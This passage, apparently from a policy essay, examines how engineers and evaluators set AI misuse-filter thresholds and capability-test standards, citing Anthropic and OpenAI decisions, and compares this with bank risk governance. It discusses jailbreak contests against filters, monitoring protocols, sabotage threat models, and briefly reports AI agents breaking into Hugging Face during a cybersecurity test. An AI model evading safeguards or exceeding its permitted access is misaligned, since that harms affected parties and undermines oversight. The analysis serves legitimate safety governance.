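Jeffrey's solution isn't available for controls that have to act. A misuse filter estimates the probability that a request comes from someone who intends harm, and blocks the request or lets it through. It may do this millions of times a day. No executive can review each probability and decide, so somebody has to choose in advance the probability at which the filter blocks.

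Let p be the probability that a request is misuse, C the cost of refusing a legitimate user and L the loss from a misuse that gets through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because a refusal does damage only if the user was legitimate. Allowing the request has an expected cost of p × L. Blocking is therefore right when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L).

This applies the rule for rational choice that Jeffrey used, which is to pick the option with the best expected result. The engineer needs only the ratio of L to C, not a separate figure for either. The formula can also be used to find the ratio implied by a given blocking threshold. An engineer who blocks at 1% acts as if L were 99 times C, while blocking at 50% treats the two as equal, meaning that a misuse is no worse than an annoyed customer.

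Suppose a hypothetical filter examines 100,000 requests on a sensitive subject. It correctly gives 90,000 of them a 0.2% chance of being misuse, 9,000 a 5% chance and 1,000 a 60% chance, so about 1,230 of the requests are misuse.

| Filter blocks at | Implied size of L | Misuses let through | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal to C | 630 | 400 |
| 1% | 99 times C | 180 | 8,950 |
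| 0.1% | 999 times C | 0 | 98,770 |

The filter is equally accurate in all three rows. A policy that requires "robust safeguards" doesn't specify which row the engineer should choose, and the engineer may choose for ordinary reasons such as customer complaints. Douglas observes that researchers usually take their significance level from the habits of their field or from a software package. Engineers could easily adopt a filter setting the same way, without thinking of it as a judgment about how bad an attack would be.

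Executives could take over part of this decision by fixing the ratio of L to C. They would still need the engineers' help, because L is the damage an attack would do multiplied by the chance that answering this particular request brings the attack about. Suppose an attack would cause $1 billion of damage and refusing a legitimate user costs $10. If an answer raises the attacker's chance of success by 1 in 10,000, L is $100,000 and the filter should block at a probability of about 1 in 10,000. If it raises the chance by 1 in 100, L is $10 million and the filter should block at about 1 in a million. Few filters could distinguish between such small probabilities, so the practical choice may be between refusing almost everything on the subject and accepting more risk than the formula allows.

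### Ruling out a capability

A test meant to show that a model can't do something involves a similar choice. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all 20 attempts. It might still succeed occasionally. If its true success rate is s, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − s)²⁰. By the usual convention, the team rules out any success rate that would produce this result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − s)²⁰ = 0.05 gives s ≈ 0.14, so at 95% confidence the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

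To bring that figure down to 1%, the team needs about 300 runs, because 0.99ⁿ falls to about 0.05 when n is 300. With more than a few dozen runs, 3 divided by the number of runs is a good approximation of the figure.

| Runs, all failures | Success rate still possible at 95% confidence | Chance that a model with a true success rate of 5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Up to 26% | 60% |
| 20 | Up to 14% | 36% |
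| 60 | Up to 5% | 5% |
| 300 | Up to 1% | Less than 1 in a million |

The number of runs therefore determines how much risk can pass the test, although on a project plan it looks like a question of time and money. The confidence level matters too. At 99% confidence, 20 clean runs are consistent with a success rate of up to 21%, and the team needs about 460 clean runs to lower that limit to 1%.

Adding runs to a test has a drawback even if the runs are free. If a single success means that the model fails the test, a model that succeeds 1 time in 1,000 will fail a 300-run test about a quarter of the time, even though the company might have been content to release it. More runs make the team less likely to miss a dangerous model but more likely to reject one whose risk is acceptable, a trade-off much like the one the toxicologists made.

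How worrying a 14% success rate is depends on the attacker. Someone who can try five times and recognise a good answer has a better than even chance of getting one. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that the testers have got the model's best performance. If they haven't, even 300 failures may be due more to how the testers ran the model than to its limits.

Careful reporting helps executives see that they have a choice. If the team writes "no successes in 20 runs, which is consistent with a rate of up to 14%", an executive can ask for more runs, but would not know to do so if the team wrote only "the model did not show the capability".

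### Discretion on the front line

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky found something similar among teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. Legislators and senior officials set the rules for these jobs, but the goals are often vague or in conflict, there are more cases than the staff can handle, and supervisors see little of the work. Staff have to use discretion, and they develop routines to cope. For example, a police officer who can't stop every speeding driver decides which ones are worth stopping. Lipsky concluded that these decisions and routines together effectively become the policy that the public experiences.

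Like police officers, testers and safeguard engineers work with vague terms, short deadlines and managers who may not follow the details. But an officer decides one case at a time, whereas an engineer's filter setting applies to every user at once. This gives the engineer more power over the total risk. It also makes the decision easier to supervise, because a manager can find and change one setting far more easily than the habits of a thousand officers.

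Lipsky thought front-line staff deal with situations too complicated for managers to remove discretion by writing better instructions. AI companies would have the same difficulty if they tried to write a limit that left no judgment to the people applying it.

### What a complete limit would have to specify

Such a limit would have to settle every question on which two competent teams could reasonably differ. For a single dangerous capability, it would need to fix at least the following:

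- the harm, its acceptable probability, and the period and number of models that the probability covers
- the tasks that stand in for the harm, and how to grade a partial success
- the number of runs, the confidence level, and how much time, skill and computing power the testers must use
- the ratio of L to C for each kind of misuse, and how to estimate the probability that a request is misuse
- what to do when results conflict, a test breaks or something unexpected happens.

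A factory that has made the same product for decades can come reasonably close to applying a limit without further judgements about acceptable risk. AI companies are much further from being able to do this. The capability thresholds that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes cover only part of what it would require. Estimates of risk are still unreliable, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports that weaknesses in current tests also make capability thresholds hard to set and apply.

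Better methods would leave fewer open questions, but some would remain because nobody can write full instructions for situations they don't foresee. Tasks that were hard enough to test one model may be too easy or irrelevant for the next. A team that keeps using a test it knows is weak is making a choice about risk, even though it is following the rules. Very exact rules are also easier to game, since a developer that knows the tasks and the pass mark can prepare a model for them.

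A company would also need someone to fill in the list, and the people who know enough to do it are mostly the testers and engineers whose discretion the list would remove.

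## Choices about risk made by evaluators and safeguard engineers

The people who test AI models and build their safeguards decide much of what a written limit leaves open. Documents from Anthropic and OpenAI record some of the choices their staff have made, often with numbers. Most of these choices fall into seven kinds, each of which can change how much risk remains without a change in company policy.

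| Choice | A laxer answer | What could then get through |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model: which routes to harm to consider | Study only the likeliest routes | An attack by a route nobody studied |
| Elicitation: how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities | Stop after simple prompts | An ability that a determined user would find |
| Proxy tests and pass marks | Set the danger mark high | A dangerous model that scores just below it |
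| Burden of proof | Treat an unclear result as safe | A model that testers suspect but can't prove is dangerous |
| Scope of safeguards | Cover fewer weapons or fewer attackers | Misuse or theft that nobody built a defence against |
| Filter setting | Block only near-certain misuse | More harmful requests |
| Response time | Allow weeks to fix a known gap | Attacks made in the meantime |

### Different answers from the same data

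Like the pathologists who counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides, other analysts have reached different results from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors, and neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the spread.

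*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020) describes a similar experiment with brain scans. Seventy teams tested the same nine hypotheses, and no two analysed the data in the same way. On average, about a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority on each hypothesis. Even teams with very similar intermediate results sometimes reached different conclusions.

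These experiments are strong evidence against the pure application view, at least for complicated questions. Results would probably vary less among members of a safety team, because the researchers could choose their own methods, while a company can require its testers to follow a detailed protocol. AI companies usually publish one assessment of a model, so outsiders can see some of the choices the staff made but not what a second team would have concluded.

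### Which threats to consider

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The company's policy required these safeguards to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to decide what "robust" meant, and said in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it couldn't justify a numerical target. It decided it would be enough to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone get such a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that people could read the policy more strictly, as requiring protection against unlikely routes too, or safeguards that never fail. It rejected these readings partly because the burdens they imposed would be out of proportion to their benefits.

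Anthropic narrowed the task further through its threat model. It expected that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon, so its main analysis left out attacks in which someone quickly gets a good plan from the model and then carries it out alone. The company said it was "not in a position to have a confident view" on how likely such attacks were, but it believed the safeguards would reduce the risk from them as well.

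OpenAI makes similar choices in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It builds its weapons safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats and gives priority to biological tests, because it thinks biological attacks could do the most harm. It says it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. These are sensible reasons for dividing limited work this way, but as a result a model can pass with much less evidence about some dangers than about others.

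### How hard to look for dangerous abilities

A model's score depends on how testers run it, so they have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, or getting its best performance. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic instructed testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to keep a sixfold buffer between a model and a threshold. In the 2024 version, Anthropic dropped both figures and asked testers to match the effort they would expect from a realistic attacker. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), specific methods go out of date, and the science of testing was too immature to say how large the buffer should be.

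The change required testers to judge how skilled and persistent an attacker would be, which is partly a judgment about risk. It didn't necessarily loosen the policy, because a fixed percentage can easily be too low.

Anthropic reported in October 2024 that some of its earlier tests had not used basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, but it thought the tests were unlikely to have missed much. It had also finished one round of tests three days late so that its teams could improve their elicitation. The company then extended the normal interval between rounds from three months to six because the short deadline had led to rushed work. The change gave testers more time for each assessment, but a model that kept improving after its initial training could go longer before anyone fully reassessed it.

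A team can raise a model's score considerably by improving its *scaffolding*, the software that organises the model's work, for instance by letting it run code and try again. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum post, reports a later case in which Claude Opus 4.6, with an experimental scaffold, achieved a 427-fold speed-up on a task where the threshold was 100-fold. The post equates a 300-fold speed-up with roughly 40 hours of expert work. Teams have no obvious point at which to stop inventing better scaffolds, so a deadline or budget will often decide when they stop.

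### Where to put the pass mark

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial to see how much the model would help amateurs plan to acquire a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. One group used only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

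*Primers • Claude 4* reports that the group without Claude scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had set the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 1.70 times as high as the group without Claude.

The Opus 4 group scored 63% and would have needed 70% to reach the limit. If the group without Claude had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, 63% would have been enough. Both scores had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, so a trial of this size couldn't reliably distinguish a model just below the limit from one just above it. Testers who applied the limit literally would have passed Opus 4. Anthropic decided that the result was "sufficiently close" that it couldn't rule out the danger, and in this case its discretion led to stronger safeguards.

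Even a precise result would not settle how much a written plan shows about someone's ability to make a weapon. Shortly after the release, Ho and Berg asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and what such tests can show.

Pass marks also affect how strong a safeguard appears. In a public contest, Anthropic asked people to defeat an earlier version of its filters and get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic found that 339 people got past the filters on the first question, but only four of them got answers to all eight. Those four took at least 33 hours each and 50 on average.

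An answer counted as a success if it earned enough points for correct detail, but the standard was stricter on some questions than others, relative to the average score of a model without safeguards. Two questions each required 4 points, but the unprotected model averaged 9.6 on one and 4.4 on the other. Lower thresholds might have let more people finish. Anthropic noted that most successful answers had less detail than the unprotected model's, which it took as some evidence that jailbreaks make a model less useful. It also acknowledged that contestants tended to move on as soon as they passed, so their scores don't measure how much detail they could have extracted.

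### What to do when the result is unclear

The burden of proof matters most for models near a threshold. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. It did this with Opus 4. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wanted to "bias towards caution" if it was unsure. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company was still working out whether the stricter safeguards were necessary and might return to the older ones if they weren't.

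OpenAI used the same rule for its Astra model the following year. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Its training data might have included some of the answers, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke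 out of a well-protected browser and took control of a well-protected operating system.

For those 25 days, OpenAI took precautions against a capability that it hadn't yet confirmed. If the rule had required confirmation before precautions, the paused work could have continued until then. OpenAI was rewriting its framework at the time, but it assessed Astra against the existing definition of the threshold.

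The rule still requires someone to decide when a capability has been ruled out. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic needed to know whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that those tests could no longer provide evidence that it was below the threshold. Anthropic had already surveyed staff as one of its tests of the previous model, Opus 4.5. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the decision for Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

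METR also found that one of the 16 had never directly answered the important question of whether the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. A 50% cut-off is lenient for ruling something out, because an estimate of 40% would still fall below it.

Staff also differed widely on how much the model helped them. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), quoting Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, reports that estimates of productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. Some of that spread probably reflects real differences between jobs, but it suggests that the result could depend a good deal on whom the company asked.

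In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who didn't expect the model to be dangerous but thought the evidence looked flimsy. Only 11 of the 16 people surveyed had given a strong signal at first, and he worried about groupthink and social pressure. People who use a model every day for research may be a better guide than an outdated test to whether it could do a colleague's job, but they also work for the company whose model they are judging.

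The survey had less effect on the safeguards than it might seem. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a detailed argument that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, because it did not want to rely only on an assessment as subjective as the survey.

### What the safeguards cover

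Anthropic's threshold covered four types of weapon, but the new filters on Opus 4 initially covered only biological ones. Anthropic said it was considering extending them to some of the others. The model was still trained to refuse harmful requests about all four, so the choice left fewer layers of protection against the other three.

About a week before the release, Anthropic also dropped its requirement to protect the model against the employees with the most direct opportunity to steal it. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people stealing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) committed the company to mitigating "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defined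 as people who have continuing access to the systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access.

Anthropic said it made the change because its main worry about weapons was many people getting unrestricted use of the model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It said few employees could carry out a theft, so leaving them out didn't significantly affect the risk. For the threshold on AI research, the company was more concerned about a model sabotaging the company's work from inside than about someone stealing the model.

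The argument about weapons is weaker if a thief publishes the stolen model, because many people could then use it without safeguards. Anthropic considered that possibility in its safeguards report and judged it unlikely. It also had controls that went beyond the revised standard. Any employee who wanted access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval.

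Staffing was another loose part of the standard. Anthropic had expected that meeting the standard would require roughly 5% to 10% of employees to work on security. At the release, it counted 5.2% in "security and security-adjacent roles" and considered the commitment met. That figure is so close to the 5% minimum that the result could depend on which jobs Anthropic counted as security-adjacent.

### How sensitive to make the filters

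The main drawbacks of misuse filters are that they refuse some harmless requests and use computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the research behind Anthropic's filters. One version raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

Anthropic deployed smaller filters than the ones contestants had tried to defeat, with a lower target for false positives, which are harmless requests blocked by mistake. It warned that the new filters might therefore be easier to beat than the contest suggested. On a set of attacks from an earlier bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses, the new filters blocked 98.3% and the old ones 93.1%. This result is reassuring about known attacks, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to find new ones, as the contest did.

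Anthropic also reported the effects of patching a filter. Engineers trained the filter on thousands of variations of attacks that people had already tried. The share of later attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how common attacks are. If the same rates applied to a million advanced biology questions, of which 1,000 were attacks, the patch would stop about 105 more attacks and refuse about 36,000 more harmless questions. An engineer who installed it would be treating one successful attack as at least 340 times as bad as one mistaken refusal. Most people would accept that ratio for biological weapons, but it would be hard to defend for a filter against rude jokes. Anthropic thought training on more examples of harmless advanced biology could probably reduce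 the false positives.

OpenAI's Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and OpenAI first gave access to the model's most advanced abilities to a small group of testers. The company expected the safeguards at launch to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and planned to adjust them later. It deliberately started on the cautious side, even though this hindered some legitimate users, including people who defend networks.

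Neither company says who chose these settings. Anthropic disclosed the lower target for false positives in its safeguards report, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer accepted the trade-off when they approved the safeguards, even if engineers proposed it.

### How quickly to respond

No filter stops everything, so a company also has to decide how long it can tolerate a known weakness. Anthropic expected that it could often fix a jailbreak within one to ten days, although a fundamental flaw might take weeks or months. Building a new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took another hour or two, but deploying it could add days. The company's response depended partly on the effect on legitimate users.

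Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on one day in every five to ten (36 to 73 days a year), or less often. This was a forecast, not a limit, and Anthropic said it would consider expensive fixes if jailbreaks were available far more often. The company found the forecast acceptable largely because it thought an attacker would need help for weeks or months and would keep losing access. If an attacker needed help for only an afternoon, the same jailbreaks would be much more dangerous. The threat model chosen at the start of the assessment therefore affected how fast the engineers had to work at the end.

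OpenAI set a much shorter time limit for responding to its own models' behaviour during training and testing. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up worrying activity. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Because the rule sets both the response time and the burden of proof, staff on duty have less to decide under pressure.

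Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly internal use of its best models and its largest training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI now requires monitoring for all such tests of its more capable models.

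### What staff and leaders knew

It is much easier to show that these choices affect the outcome than to show that staff knew they were setting a risk tolerance. Anthropic's safeguards report is unusually clear evidence that staff knew, because it lists stricter readings of the policy and explains why the company rejected them. Records of pass marks and filter settings usually include less reasoning, so they rarely show whether anyone considered the extra risk.

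There is even less evidence that leaders would have chosen differently. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them, so the change to the insider rule wasn't a staff decision. The company also published it in a changelog. Leaders had deliberately delegated some of the other choices. The board used to approve tests in advance, but the company ended this in 2024 because its best tests changed too often. The policy also openly left testers to decide how many hours of attack a safeguard must withstand and what counts as a pass.

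Leaders who delegate a choice may still dislike the result. To check for this, a company could, for example, show executives the expected number of missed attacks and mistaken refusals at several filter settings and ask which they would accept, before engineers choose a setting. It could then compare the executives' answer with the engineers' choice.

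## The three lines model: risk owners, risk managers and internal audit

When an engineer's choice of test or filter setting changes how much risk an AI company takes, somebody else has to notice and be able to object. Banks and many other large companies use the three lines model to assign that job. Operational managers own the risks, specialists in risk and compliance oversee and challenge them, and internal auditors tell the board how well both groups are doing.

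The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of chief auditors in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of those at financial institutions said the same.

### Who does what

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, publishes the standard account of the model. The IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013) describes three groups:

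- Operational managers own the risks. They design the controls, run them from day to day and fix them when they fail.
- Risk and compliance functions help managers decide how much exposure to aim for, supply methods and training, and monitor whether the controls work. They report mainly to senior management.
- Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to senior management and the board.

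In the earlier misuse filter example, an engineering manager decides to block requests that have at least a 1% chance of being misuse. A risk manager asks how bad an attack the engineering manager assumed when choosing that threshold, and whether the executives agree with the assumption. An internal auditor checks that the risk manager asked these questions, and tells the board if not.

The IIA revised the model in 2020 and removed "defense" from its name. The "lines" now stand for roles, so one team can both manage a risk and help oversee it. A chief risk officer may report directly to the board, but even then risk and compliance staff are "never fully independent from management". Internal audit must be independent. The board hires and fires its head, and auditors may not give assurance on work they recently ran themselves.

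The board also sets the organisation's risk appetite and delegates the work of staying within it. This is a larger role than COSO's framework gives the board, but someone still has to turn the appetite into limits on particular risks. The IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, a guide to the revision, describes risk staff who determine limits or set policy as "in the kitchen making sausages", meaning that they are doing management's work and can't also judge it independently.

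In the 2013 version, risk functions also had the task of spotting shifts in the organisation's "implicit risk appetite". This is useful for AI companies because the risk an organisation actually takes can drift while its written statement stays the same, and the task makes a particular group responsible for noticing.

### Fitting the model to an AI company

Research and product managers would own the risks at an AI company. Responsibility would start with the manager of a single AI product at a large technology firm, or with the senior researcher leading a project at a smaller laboratory. It would run up to one executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientist, because people who share responsibility can more easily assume that someone else is dealing with a problem. These managers would have their models tested for dangerous abilities, build safeguards, protect the model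 weights and report the overall level of risk to the board.

A risk management team under a chief risk officer would support and challenge the risk owners. Large technology companies already have such teams, but mostly use them for business risks such as lawsuits and reputational damage. They could extend the team's job to cover harm to the public, which would avoid creating a second team with overlapping duties. A smaller laboratory might have to build a team from scratch. Lawyers would also belong in this group if they only advise. If they decide whether a product complies with the law, they are running a control that somebody else should check.

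Technical safety, ethics and policy teams seem well suited to the overseeing role, but they rarely see risk management as their responsibility. A company could reasonably give the role to a dedicated risk team instead, but its safety researchers may be the only people there who can judge whether a test of a dangerous capability was sound.

Internal auditors would interview research leads, sit in on development meetings and review the company's safety framework. They might also hire outside testers to look for risks everyone else had missed. A large firm could add AI specialists to its existing audit department, while a laboratory without an audit department would need to appoint at least one auditor. Part-time directors depend heavily on what executives tell them, so an auditor who reports to the board gives them another source of information.

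### The same division in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on severe risks, divides responsibility in nearly the same way as the three lines model.

| Three lines model | Likely holder at an AI company | Term in the EU Code |
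|---|---|---|
| Board | A risk or audit committee of the board | Oversight |
| Operational managers | Heads of research and product, and the managers under them | Ownership |
| Risk and compliance functions | Chief risk officer and risk team | Support and monitoring |
| Internal audit | Head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | Assurance |

The Code presumes that a company has met this part if it fills the roles roughly as the table shows. Under that template, the executive who monitors risk must not also be responsible for research, product development or other work that creates the risk. Small and medium-sized companies get a lighter version without this ban. Companies must also give people in all four roles suitable staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a risk manager who can't run the model can only read other people's test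 results.

None of the four responsibilities explicitly includes choosing the limit. The company has to describe and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, and its own procedures determine who approves them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that fixing the criteria in advance at least stops companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This prevents changes to the wording of the criteria, but a company can still loosen a limit by changing how it measures the risk, as two bank failures described below show.

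### Which AI companies have such roles

In 2023, neither the large technology companies nor the leading AI laboratories appeared to have adopted the whole model. The technology companies did have internal audit departments, and OpenAI had just set up a Preparedness team to study severe risks.

AI companies have since filled some of the roles. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group comes close to filling the support and monitoring role, and its Safety and Security Committee comes close to filling the oversight role. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU Code in 2025, while Meta declined. These companies' safety frameworks feature executives and advisory groups much more prominently than internal audit.

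The separation between owning a risk and monitoring it can also be weak. In October 2024, Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. The previous holder of the post had been its chief technology officer. With a senior scientist in the post, the person judging the evidence understands it. But to fit the EU template, a company with this arrangement would probably have to count the officer as a risk owner and have another executive monitor the risk.

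### JPMorgan and the London Whale

Banks have used the model longest, and they offer the best evidence of how it can fail. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which managed $350 billion of spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The positions were so large that they became known as the London Whale trades.

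The unit's limit on value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on 95% of trading days, was $95 million, and the limit for the whole bank was $125 million. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the unit's trading broke both limits on 16 January. The bankwide breach lasted four days, and the bank's most senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, were notified of it.

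The unit's managers expected a new VaR model, which an analyst in the unit had been developing, to solve the problem without the obvious step of cutting the positions. On 20 January, the unit's chief risk officer told the bank's chief risk officer that the new model was the most important remedy and would reduce the portfolio's measured risk by 44%. Three days later, Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bankwide limit to $140 million, which allowed time for the model to get through review. Dimon later told the investigators that he could normally make such a decision in "seconds", relying on his risk managers' recommendation.

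The bank approved the new model on 30 January. Its risk estimate was half the old model's for the same positions on the same day, and the gap grew as the traders bought more.

| Positions held on | VaR under the old model | VaR under the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2012 | $132 million | $66 million |
| 6 April 2012 | $192 million | $68 million |

When the bank changed the model, it would have had to cut the unit's limit from $95 million to about $48 million to keep its tolerance the same. Somebody recommended a cut to $70 million, but the bank left the limit unchanged. Even $70 million would have been too loose, because in April the traders would still have been just inside it, while their risk under the old model was twice the original limit.

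That January, the bank raised its bankwide limit by 12% for about a week, which needed the chief executive's approval. The model change doubled the risk that the unit could take within its own limit, and a technical review group in the bank's risk division approved it. Dimon knew the model change was coming, because the email asking him to raise the limit mentioned the expected 44% reduction, but nobody seems to have presented it to him as a decision to accept more risk.

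JPMorgan denied that it changed the model to give the traders more room. Its analysts thought the old model overstated the risk, and a better model can properly produce a lower number. But the bank admitted that the approval was "hurried". It would normally have run the two models side by side for several months. The review group found problems and asked for plans to fix them, but the developers never completed those plans. The new model contained calculation errors and relied on data entered by hand, and the bank withdrew it on 10 May. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the approval was rushed because the traders wanted to end the breach. Dimon told Congress that the model had "allowed them to take more risk".

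JPMorgan's central modelling staff, who worked outside the unit, did produce a useful warning. In February, a different measure they calculated showed that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. The unit's chief market risk officer wrote that the numbers "look like garbage", and later said he meant they were unreliable. The central team checked its figures and explained that the increase came from the unit's own purchases, but by the time it had persuaded the head of the unit, the traders had made their most damaging trades. The central team had the skill to see the danger but was not in a position to stop the trading during the dispute.

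### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after a rise in interest rates. It had put much of its customers' money into long-dated securities, which lose value when rates rise, while customers could withdraw their deposits at short notice. Its board set limits on this kind of risk, but the Federal Reserve found in its review of the failure that the bank had broken its long-term limits on and off since 2017.

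In April 2022, the bank responded to the breach by assuming that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer. This made the deposits look like a better match for long-dated securities and lowered the measured risk. The Federal Reserve called the new assumptions "counterintuitive" and said that the bank had used them instead of managing the actual risk. Over the same period, the bank removed hedges that would have protected it against higher interest rates.

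The bank's risk staff and auditors were in a weak position to object. The bank had no permanent chief risk officer for much of 2022. In May of that year, the Federal Reserve recorded serious weaknesses in its risk management programme. The Federal Reserve also found serious weaknesses in the effectiveness of its internal audit. In November, seven months after the bank changed its assumptions, supervisors added a finding about how it modelled interest rate risk.

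Both banks kept the written limit but changed how they measured risk against it. An outsider who read only the limits would have seen no change in tolerance. The two cases don't show how often this happens, because banks that changed a model for good reasons and suffered no loss did not attract official inquiries.

### Statistical evidence

Studies of many banks at once avoid that problem. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined around 70 of the largest US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was, based on factors such as whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

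During the financial crisis, banks that had scored higher on the index beforehand had fewer bad loans, better results and lower tail risk (exposure to rare but very large losses). Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk the next year.

Using the index from a year earlier makes it less likely that losses caused the weak risk functions, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. In that case, a reckless bank that made the same appointment would gain much less than the figures suggest.

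A similar study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. It too measured performance by share returns and profits, which are a poor guide to how much harm a company does to other people.

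There is less evidence on internal audit. Carcello and colleagues (2020) surveyed chief auditors at 37 multinational companies in Germany and compared audited business units with unaudited ones. Managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk. The risk may have fallen, or the audit may have reassured the managers, and a survey of this kind can't easily separate the two.

There seem to be no good studies of whether the three lines model as a whole reduces risk. Researchers can't randomly assign companies to adopt it, and companies apply it in such different ways that they are hard to compare. The bank studies are better evidence for giving risk officers high pay, senior rank and access to the board than for any particular arrangement of departments.

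### Criticisms and replies

A common complaint is that the model blurs responsibility. *Three Lines of Defence* (Davies and Zhivitskaya, 2018) describes the worry that when several people are in charge, no one really is. A product manager may take a risk expecting the risk team to catch any mistake, while the risk team assumes that the manager has already checked. According to the Chartered IIA's *Risk management and internal audit*, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had failed in banks, partly because the lines were blurred and partly because staff who earned revenue had more status than those in risk, compliance and audit.

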